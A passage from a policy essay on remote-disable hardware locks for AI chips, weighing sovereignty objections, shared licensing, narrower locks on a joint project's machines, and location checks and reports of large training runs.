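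### Would a narrower lock satisfy the sovereignty objection?

Some governments will object to hardware locks even if open designs and inspections show that the locks work as promised. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disabling political, because it would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, power over machines that other countries depend on. He contrasts this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which works with the consent of its member states and can't switch off a nuclear plant. He also quotes Petrie and colleagues, who doubt that fully automatic enforcement on the chip is feasible, partly because states would think it violates their sovereignty.

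Sharing the power to disable chips helps with this objection, but it can also remove the veto. A state is best protected from the others if a licence from any one government is enough to run the chips, but that rule would also leave the members of a joint project unable to stop the host.

Aarne and Petrie would also limit enforcement to specialised AI chips, which protects individuals by exempting their personal devices. But this would not have satisfied China, whose complaint was about an AI chip. A joint project could go further and lock only its own machines, leaving countries outside the project in full control of theirs. That seems a good answer to those countries' objection, unless they come to rely on AI services that the project's members can turn off.

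Consent is only a partial answer for the members themselves. The host would consent when it joined, but a government can normally withdraw its consent later, and the lock would prevent the host from taking the machines with it if it left. Aarne and Petrie see it as a major advantage that no state could suddenly abandon the rules. A future American government might see the same feature as foreign control over machines that run its hospitals or air defences. Guaranteeing a short list of essential services would make the lock easier to accept, but the other members would still control what the host could train.

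The limit also leaves the host free to train a replacement model on its other chips. Extending the locks to American cloud companies would bring back the sovereignty objection, this time from companies and foreign customers that never joined the project. They would more readily accept location checks and reports of large training runs. Those measures would give the other members a better chance of learning about a secret run, but no way to stop it remotely.
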